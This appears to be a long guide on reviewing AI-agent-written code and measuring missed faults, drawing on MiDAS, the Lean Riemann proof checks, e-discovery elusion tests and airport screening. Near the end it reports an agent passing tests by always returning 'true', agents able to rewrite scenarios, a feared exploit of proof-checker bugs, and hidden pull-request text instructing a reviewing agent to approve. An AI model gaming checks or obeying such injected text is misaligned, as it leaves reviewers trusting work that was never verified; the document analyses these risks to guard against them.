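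| How late would someone notice? | The next user sees it | The people affected don't know, or nobody listens to them |

How long an error could go unnoticed is easy to neglect. Suppose a billing error overcharges customers by $5 on each of 2,000 invoices a day. Customers lose $10,000 if someone notices on the first day, but $900,000 if nobody notices for 90 days.

Software teams can get a first hint of how many people a fault might affect from the code itself. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler suggests looking more closely at a change to a file that ten or more other parts of the program call. The number of callers indicates how far a fault could spread, not how serious it would be, so a rarely called function that deletes accounts also deserves close review.

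The list should describe what the code does, because folder names can mislead. A team that reviewed only its login folder would have missed the misplaced login code on Böckeler's dashboard.

### Why a good score is not enough

The decision rule for reviews multiplies the chance of a fault by the loss it would cause. In a high-cost area the loss is large, but the chance is usually small and therefore hard to estimate. For example, the billing error causes a loss of $900,000. If a review costs $20 and the reviewer catches 60% of faults, the review is worth its cost when more than about one change in 27,000 contains such a fault.

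A team would need to examine about 81,000 passed changes and find no faults to show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 27,000 passed changes contain one. Few teams will ever make that many changes to their billing code, so reviewing every change takes less work than finding out whether the reviews are necessary. A check's score doesn't solve the problem, because whoever calibrated it had few examples of rare faults.

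### Michigan's fraud decisions

Human review doesn't guarantee much either. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in benefit claims. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), ruling early in the case, when it had to take the claimants' allegations as true.

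According to those allegations, MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March might appear to have worked while claiming. The system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded the case as fraud. Claimants faced a penalty of up to four times the benefits in question, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

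The agency stopped the automatic decisions in 2015 and later reviewed its fraud findings from that period. It announced the final results in 2017.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

(The figure of 93% that people often quote comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 automatic decisions.)

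The difference doesn't show that staff halved the error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random and staff may have received a different mix of cases. But staff took part in nearly 10,000 wrong findings of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and in many cases the file probably contained an employer's figures, the system's calculation and no reply from the claimant, none of which shows intent. A careful reader could have noticed that evidence of intent was missing, but couldn't have obtained it without contacting someone.

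MiDAS meets all four criteria for an area where a miss does the most harm. Its findings seriously harmed tens of thousands of people, who had trouble getting the findings corrected. In 2022, seven years after the automatic decisions stopped, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### Evidence that the check did not use

Validation means comparing a result with evidence that the automated check did not use, so rereading the check's calculation does not count. In Michigan, a reviewer could have talked to the claimant or used a week-by-week pay record from the employer.

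A software team can lose this independence without noticing when one agent writes both the code and its tests. Suppose the owner of the chat dashboard asks an agent to erase members' data 90 days after they leave the company. The agent takes "leave" to mean that a member has stopped posting, so it counts from the last message. It then writes a test with an invented member whose last message is 91 days old. The test passes because the program erases that member's data, but the program will also erase the records of an employee who doesn't post for more than 90 days while on parental leave.

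If the agent misreads one request in 20, and someone else independently writes tests from the request that catch 80% of those misreadings, one request in 100 ends in a wrong program that passes. If the tests are based on the same misreading, the figure stays at one in 20. More tests from the same agent won't help, and neither will mutation testing, which plants small faults to check whether the tests detect them, because it treats the program's current behaviour as correct.

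Böckeler let an agent write her whole test suite with little oversight, partly to see how well the suite would catch later breakages. She set aside whether the tests described the right behaviour, which she considers a much harder question. She also thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to review every test, which is a good reason for reviewers to focus on the short list of areas where a miss would do the most harm.

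Some of her colleagues use what *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls approved fixtures, in which a person approves example results and later runs have to match them. They find that this suits some areas better than others, and it would suit the erasure rule well. The reviewer could take 20 former and current employees from the personnel records, work out by hand whose data should be erased, and compare the result with the program's list before the program erases anything.

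### The Riemann hypothesis

In an extreme case from mathematics, an automated check leaves almost nothing for people to inspect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

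Lean shows that a statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that it is the intended statement. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of code appears to state Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the coded statement is false, because Lean's whole numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

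A translation mistake that makes a statement false would come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, though the examples come from academic research.

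For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on the project that put it there. In ordinary notation, it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which are known zeros of the zeta function. The Lean statement must also exclude 1, because the zeta function has no value there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A number theorist can check this line in a few minutes, although its meaning also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ.

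*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day after its release. The mathematicians Sutherland and Rubinstein also published detailed checks, Sutherland in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table shows what could have gone wrong and how people ruled it out.

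| Possible fault | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement differs from the conjecture | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| The code proves some other theorem | Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to the theorem proved |
| Someone changed a definition in the library | Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte |
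| The proof assumes something unproved | Rubinstein scanned all the source files and listed the axioms, and found only Lean's three standard ones |
| The proof checker has a bug | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

Rubinstein's check covered five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. He presented the Lean statement of each theorem and explained why it matches the conjecture. He then compiled all 175,187 files and checked them with Lean's kernel, the small program that determines whether a proof is valid. A second, separately written kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. None of these checks found an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements, and it also passed Rubinstein's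 checks.

The last row of the table matters more than it used to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, which made people wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He had seen no agent try this without being asked to. Even so, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used in November, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

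Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model found the proof. This connection does little to reduce the checks' independence, because deterministic programs produced the results and anyone can rerun them. Dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same exported file.

The people who certified the proof had to understand only one line and the definitions behind it, not the argument. Most results require more checking. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

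Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume the code covered the main theorem.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied machine-checked proof to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash them by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs.

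Each of these libraries already had small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. Random testing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude instead proved that a test program would not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size (64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random testing had missed.

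The proofs are about the compiled code, which avoids the common risk that an AI model rewrites a program incorrectly in a mathematical language and then proves something about the incorrect version. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which Claude had to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to what etcd does. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

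The limits of the 123 proofs are still considerable. They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, one family of processor, so they don't directly apply to the same library on an ordinary laptop. They also cover only what the test programs call. And most of them establish that the program doesn't crash, which is much less than being correct. An image library that returned every picture upside down could satisfy such a proof. (Claude did go further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard.)

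A reviewer who wants to rely on one of these proofs therefore has some reading to do:

- the test program, to see which functions it calls and with what settings
- the property, to see whether it covers the harm that put the library on the list
- the assumptions about the processor, the memory and the size of the input
- the version, since some proofs hold only after a bug fix that the team may not have installed

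This is far less reading than the 180 million lines of proof, and a person can do it. Other verified software needs the same kind of reading. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a proof about SP1, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The reviewers went through the code and separated what it proved from what it assumed. Some assumptions were standard, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel, and others were specific to the project, such as the consistency of the system's memory.

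Ordinary testing remains useful because it reaches code the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes feeding generated inputs to a verified version of zlib and finding a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the guarantees for the company's own cryptographic library cover only the verified modules. Cryspen therefore reviews and tests the rest, partly with standard test cases that other people wrote.

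### Working practices for high-cost areas

Each area on the list needs a named owner who knows what correct behaviour means there and can refuse a change. For the erasure rule, this might be whoever is responsible for employees' data, who could have quickly explained that "leave" meant leaving the company. The owner should also record the facts reviewers will need, such as where to find the official leaving dates.

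A second reviewer is worth having if the two work separately. In the earlier routing example, one reviewer misses 40% of the faults in passed items. Two reviewers whose misses were unrelated would both miss only 16%, although in practice both tend to miss the harder faults. The gain shrinks further if the second reviewer starts from the first one's verdict, as the second readers in Sossavi's study did. The MASAI trial kept double reading for the riskiest mammograms. A software team could do the same for the erasure rule, with one person reading the code while another works out the expected list of names from the request alone.

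Some organisations require a more senior reviewer. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes after a series of outages. The contributing factors listed in an internal note included new uses of generative AI for which good practice and safeguards were not yet fully established. Amazon disputed parts of the report and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools.

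A senior engineer may recognise a dangerous change that a junior colleague would approve. But a senior engineer who sees only the agent's code and its passing tests has no more evidence than the junior colleague, and is in much the same position as the staff in Michigan. A sign-off rule would be stronger if it required the approver to name one thing they had compared the result with, such as the personnel records.

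A trial under real conditions can produce evidence that nobody thought to look for. The new program runs on live data, but its decisions have no effect until people have compared them with what should have happened. For the erasure rule, the program could produce its list every night for a month without deleting anything. An employee on parental leave would then appear on the list before their data was deleted.

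Releasing a change in stages limits the harm from whatever the trial misses. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, releasing the change to 100 users has about a 10% chance of exposing it, while releasing it to 3,000 has about a 95% chance. These figures assume that someone notices the fault, so the first stage should include people the team will contact. It also helps to make the action reversible for a while, for example by hiding a member's data for 30 days before erasing it.

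A very small first stage is enough to reveal frequent faults. If Michigan had held back its first 20 automatic findings and obtained each claimant's explanation and pay records, an 85% error rate would have shown up as about 17 wrong findings.

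## Measuring what the checks and the reviewer miss

Most checks fail less often and less visibly than Michigan's did. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler asks whether a check that never fires is a sign of good work or of poor detection, and the check's own log isn't enough to tell which.

The people who use a check every day may not know how much it misses. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out how many cases it missed.

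To find out, someone has to examine work that the check passed, or plant faults and see who finds them.

### Auditing a random sample of passed items

The simplest method is to draw passed items at random and have someone read them carefully. If the reader finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean sample of n items would turn up only 5% of the time:

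(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a sample of 300 items is clean, the upper bound on the rate of missed errors is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items.

Finding no faults in a sample of 300 passed items is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the earlier routing example, the check flagged 160 faulty items and passed 9,350 items, 40 of them faulty. A sample of 300 of those passed items would contain no faults about 27% of the time. The team could then conclude only that the passed items probably included fewer than about 93 faulty ones. If there were 93, the check would have caught 63% of faults, compared with the 80% it actually caught.

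This also assumes that the auditor notices every fault in the sample. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, the bound for 300 clean items rises from 1% to about 1.7%. An audit therefore needs a slower and more careful reading than routine review, preferably by someone who can't see the checks' results.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have used this method for years. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software usually narrows down the collection first. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents the software excluded to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

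A 2023 patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how to interpret the result. Favro, the court's special master, ruled on it in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius had redone its email searches and produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 remaining documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

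Even that low rate implies about 490 relevant documents in the whole pile. Because the estimate rests on only two finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. One extra search term then turned up 28 more documents, all relevant. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review another 50 documents that matched a further term. He noted that when relevant documents are rare and the pile is large, more searches may be worthwhile even if the elusion rate is low. The false omission rate has the same weakness.

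Many elusion tests also sample only the documents that nobody read, so they can't detect mistakes by the reviewers. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents:

| Documents | Number | Relevant documents in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
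| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read them | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents means assuming that all 250,000 documents the reviewers marked relevant are relevant. With 80,000 missed documents added to the total, the process seems to have found 76% of the relevant documents. Sampling all three groups lowers that estimate to 37%.

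Reviewers this careless would be unusual, but the problem is real. ACEDS cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test suggested that a review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert who did a blind reading of a random sample from the whole collection put the figure at 64%. The article's author works for an e-discovery company and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But judges have also accepted the argument. In April 2025, the judge in a case about insulin prices required samples from the full collection.

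In the routing example, a team that reviews only flagged items lets 56 faulty ones through. The check correctly flagged 16 of these, but the reviewer cleared them. An audit of items the check passed would miss those 16, so the team should also sample dismissed flags.

### Planting faults

Random audits are slow when faults are rare. Planted faults give an answer sooner because someone already knows where they are. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 88%, so the reviewer could be missing anywhere from about one in eight such faults to about half. Finding 70 of 100 narrows the interval to about 60% to 79%.

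Airports routinely use threat image projection to measure what screeners miss. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it. Typically 1% to 4% of bags get a projected threat. Making threats less rare is also meant to keep screeners alert.

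*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so projection scores measure something useful.

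The scores also have several weaknesses:

- They are too high. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who scores 90% would detect 90% of real threats.
- They need a lot of data. It took about 100 projections per screener to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with the minimum acceptable reliability. Decisions that affect someone's job require more.
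- They lose value over time. The average score rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or perhaps because they had learned to recognise the images. Once most people score around 90%, the differences between them are hard to measure.
- They leave out false alarms. A screener who reported a threat in every bag would get a perfect score.

Projected threats can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. Excluding these images would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

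Bags that were easy to screen because they held little had a much larger effect. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded these bags, which a smuggler would presumably avoid, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points.

A software team that plants faults should therefore avoid putting obvious ones in small, tidy changes. It is better to reuse faults that once reached users and place them in changes as large and messy as the real ones. The team should also include some changes without faults and count the false alarms. Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but not where, and the system must block each planted change from being merged.

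### Testing the tests

Mutation testing applies the same idea to a test suite. The planted fault might be a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". If every test still passes, the change has survived, and the tests would not catch the same mistake if a programmer made it.

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler explains why 13 changes survived in the dashboard file mentioned earlier, despite its 100% statement coverage. The file had no unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately. Its code ran only because one large acceptance test, which exercises the whole program, happened to call it. Statement coverage counts a line as covered if it runs, even when no test checks the result. A later mistake in this file could have broken a dashboard graph without any test failing.

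Some surviving mutants are harmless because the change doesn't affect what the program does. Someone has to separate these from real gaps in the tests, and Böckeler found AI very helpful for analysing the results and deciding which tests to improve first. Mutation testing also needs a lot of computing power, so she started smaller runs by hand instead of running it continuously.

The team can use the same method to answer her question about a check that never fires. Besides rerunning the check on the fault that prompted it, they can deliberately break the rule in a few new ways in a throwaway copy of the code. If the check catches every violation, it is more likely that it has never fired because nobody has broken the rule.

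### Comparing two independent reviewers

Two reviewers who examine the same work separately can estimate how many faults it contains, much as biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

For example, one reviewer finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all faults, the 24 must come from a total of about 40. The general formula is

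estimated total = (first reviewer's faults × second reviewer's faults) ÷ faults in common

which here gives 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the reviewers have found 36 different faults, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be 36 or 45.

The calculation assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. This fails if both have seen the same output from a check. For example, a piece of work might contain 60 faults, 30 of which an AI reviewer has commented on. If each person finds 90% of those 30 but only 20% of the others, each finds 33 in total. On average, about 25.5 will be on both lists, and the calculation gives a total of about 43. Together the two people have found about 40 different faults, so they would conclude that only two or three remain, when there are about 20. The estimate is too low because the AI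 pointed both of them to the same faults.

Hiding the check's output from both reviewers removes this source of error, but their lists still overlap too much because some faults are hard for everyone to find. It's safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. If two people working separately find few of the same faults, many more probably remain.

### What override rates and review times can show

Many systems already record how often reviewers override a check and how long they spend on each item. These figures take almost no effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. Sánchez proposes tracking disagreement with AI as a safety indicator, but says the idea still needs testing.

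An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. If a check gives 40 wrong verdicts in 1,000, a perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 40, but a reviewer who overrides 40 verdicts at random has the same rate.

The override rate is more useful alongside an estimate of the check's errors. In the routing example, about three quarters of the flags are false alarms, so a reviewer who dismisses only 10% of flags is probably accepting the check's verdict without much thought. A good reviewer would rarely override the check on passed items. A single rate for both queues would hide both patterns.

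Review time can rule out a careful review but can't confirm one. Nobody can read a 1,000-line change in 20 seconds, but a long review might be thorough or might include time the reviewer spent away from the code. Even time spent looking at the code doesn't guarantee a thorough review, as the earlier eye-tracking experiment showed. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the page open.

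### Does unaided skill decline?

Reviewers who rely on checks may also get worse at finding faults without them. This matters when a check is out of service or can't detect a fault. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Adjusting for the patients' age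 and sex made little difference.

The drop is probably not due to chance, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been more rushed or tired, and the patients may have differed in ways the study didn't record. Osmani also doubted that doctors who averaged over 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

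Reliance on AI may not be the whole explanation, because detection also appeared to fall when doctors used AI. After the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures that used it, below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently, suggesting that AI may look better than it is in randomised trials because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at finding adenomas without it.

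van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI fails. In a reply published with the letter, the study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

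A later trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
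|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also counted only larger growths, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Its less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

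Other studies are similarly hard to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, but the doctors were meanwhile gaining experience. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six people. So a decline is possible, but nobody has measured it well. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to reading code, where a reviewer has to understand a change as well as notice something on a screen.

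van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. Both are sensible precautions even if the Polish result turns out to have another cause.

### A modest monthly plan

A team whose checks pass a few hundred changes a month could start with the following:

- Read 25 random passed changes without seeing the checks' output. If a year's 300 changes contain no faults, the fault rate is probably below about 1%.
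- Give ten dismissed flags to a second person, mixed with flags that the first reviewer upheld. The second person shouldn't know which are which.
- Plant six faults, three in changes where the reviewer can see the checks' output and three where the reviewer can't. After a year, 36 of each would probably reveal a gap as large as the British mammogram readers' fall from 71% to 39%, but not a small one.
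- Run mutation tests on the high-cost files that changed that month, and deliberately break one rule whose check hasn't fired.
- Have two people review one high-cost change separately, without the checks' output. One change will contain too few faults for an estimate, so add up the counts over several months.
- For every fault that users report, record whether a check flagged it and whether a person read it.

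At 15 minutes each, the first two items take about nine hours a month. A smaller team can halve the numbers and wait longer for an answer. When the team changes its coding agent or its main checks, it should start a new count, because the old results came from a different process.

Six planted faults a month are enough to learn something about the process but far too few to rank the reviewers. Even if one reviewer received all six every month, it would take well over a year to reach the 100 or so that the airport needed for each screener.

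## When a person's approval counts as oversight

A team that measures its misses can say how good its review is. It may also want to claim human oversight, because customers, regulators and courts increasingly expect it. An approval log entry shows only that somebody clicked a button. The click counts as oversight if that person could have noticed that the software was wrong and done something about it.

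Some engineers think that people should stop approving most changes altogether.

### The case for ending mandatory code review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the boldest version of the argument. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues from published studies and presents no new data. His three main premises are that agents can serve every goal of review, that a person's approval of agent-written code gives no real assurance, and that human review can't keep up with the volume of code.

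He would have an independent agent review each change, with a person stepping in when the agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. He therefore opposes compulsory human review only for routine work, such as bug fixes, small features and dependency updates.

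#### Can agents serve every goal of review?

Monperrus takes four goals of code review from earlier research: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. His main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, on which the best agents went from resolving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a fix that passes the project's tests, which is a different skill from noticing what is wrong with someone else's change. He also gives no separate argument for team awareness, and he accepts that colleagues would have fewer of the informal conversations through which they learn from each other.

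The best objection to this premise is that the agents that write and review the code may share blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for security flaws and recommends specialised reviewers for them. For missed defects in general, he suggests using several reviewing agents, possibly running on different models, and requiring all of them to approve.

Suppose agents write 100 faulty changes and each reviewing agent misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, one reviewing agent lets 20 faulty changes through and two let through only 4. But if 30 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that all the agents share, every reviewing agent misses those 30 as well as 20% of the rest. One reviewing agent then lets through 44, two let through about 33, and adding more never brings the total below 30. One reviewing agent and a person who catches half of those 30 faults, and no others,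 let through 29.

Nobody knows exactly how much AI reviewers' misses overlap, but Zhang's benchmark suggests that they overlap a good deal. The four reviewers in the benchmark together caught 41.5% of the issues that people had raised. Based on their individual scores, they would have caught about 65% or more if their misses had been unrelated. Some issues may have been hard for any reviewer to catch, or hard to credit using the benchmark's tests. Either way, a second and third AI reviewer will probably add less than their individual scores suggest.

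#### Does a person's approval give any assurance?

When people wrote the code, a reviewer was an independent check on the author. Monperrus argues that an agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that nobody will spot by reading them. The reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long.

The research on automation bias and the rising approval rates on GitHub partly support this premise. But the premise also undermines his exceptions, because if people can't find faults in agent-written code, their approval gives just as little assurance for the high-risk changes he reserves for them. It seems more consistent to conclude that a quick approval gives little assurance, and that a reviewer with time and independent evidence gives more.

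A person can also know what a change is for. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32% of respondents said that AI review gave incorrect feedback at least half the time because it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, and 28% said it did so that often because it lacked context from code or documentation outside the pull request. Better tools could fix the second problem by reading more, but they can fix the first only if somebody writes the knowledge down.

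Monperrus's exception for requirements that no agent has seen covers such cases in principle, but somebody has to recognise them. An agent that misreads "any two dates" as "any calendar month" has no uncertainty to report, so it wouldn't pass the change to a person.

#### Does human review scale?

Monperrus cites research in which developers at large organisations spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and notes that feedback often takes more than a day. Agents increase the number of changes but not the number of reviewers, so the queue grows and reviewers rush.

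He is right that people can't read everything carefully, but a team can choose what its reviewers read, and his own risk threshold is one way to do that. He also calls AI review deterministic, which makes it sound more consistent than it is. Böckeler's second AI review found a problem her first had missed.

Accountability is a harder problem for Monperrus. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the case of an access-control system that fails because of an error no person saw. The engineers who designed the process, the AI provider and the company that sold the product could each blame the others. Monperrus recognises that automated approval can leave this gap in accountability, and answers that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and in monitoring after release.

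Accountability doesn't require someone to read every change, as long as a named person answers for the process and has evidence that it works. A car manufacturer, for example, is responsible for its brakes although no director inspects each set. A specific person is in charge of the brakes and has test results to rely on.

Monperrus also concedes that an attacker can hide text in a pull request that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it, and he knows of no complete defence. It is therefore also sensible to keep a human reviewer for changes from strangers.

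### What StrongDM, OWASP and Debian require

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), its co-founder Justin McCarthy bars people from writing or reviewing code on the AI team he started with two colleagues in July 2025.

The team soon found that tests alone weren't enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true". It now relies on scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase so that agents can't rewrite them to match the code. The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira. A model then estimates what share of the attempts would satisfy the user.

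People still design the specifications, curate the scenarios and watch the scores, which Morris would call working on the loop. The scenarios are more independent than tests written alongside the code because they are kept away from the agents. But a model also judges the results, so it may miss the same things as the model that wrote the code, as Stanford Law School points out. McCarthy gives no defect counts to show how much this matters. His rule is stricter than Monperrus's proposal, which would keep a human reviewer for security-critical code in regulated systems, and than the practice of Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, where human review was optional.

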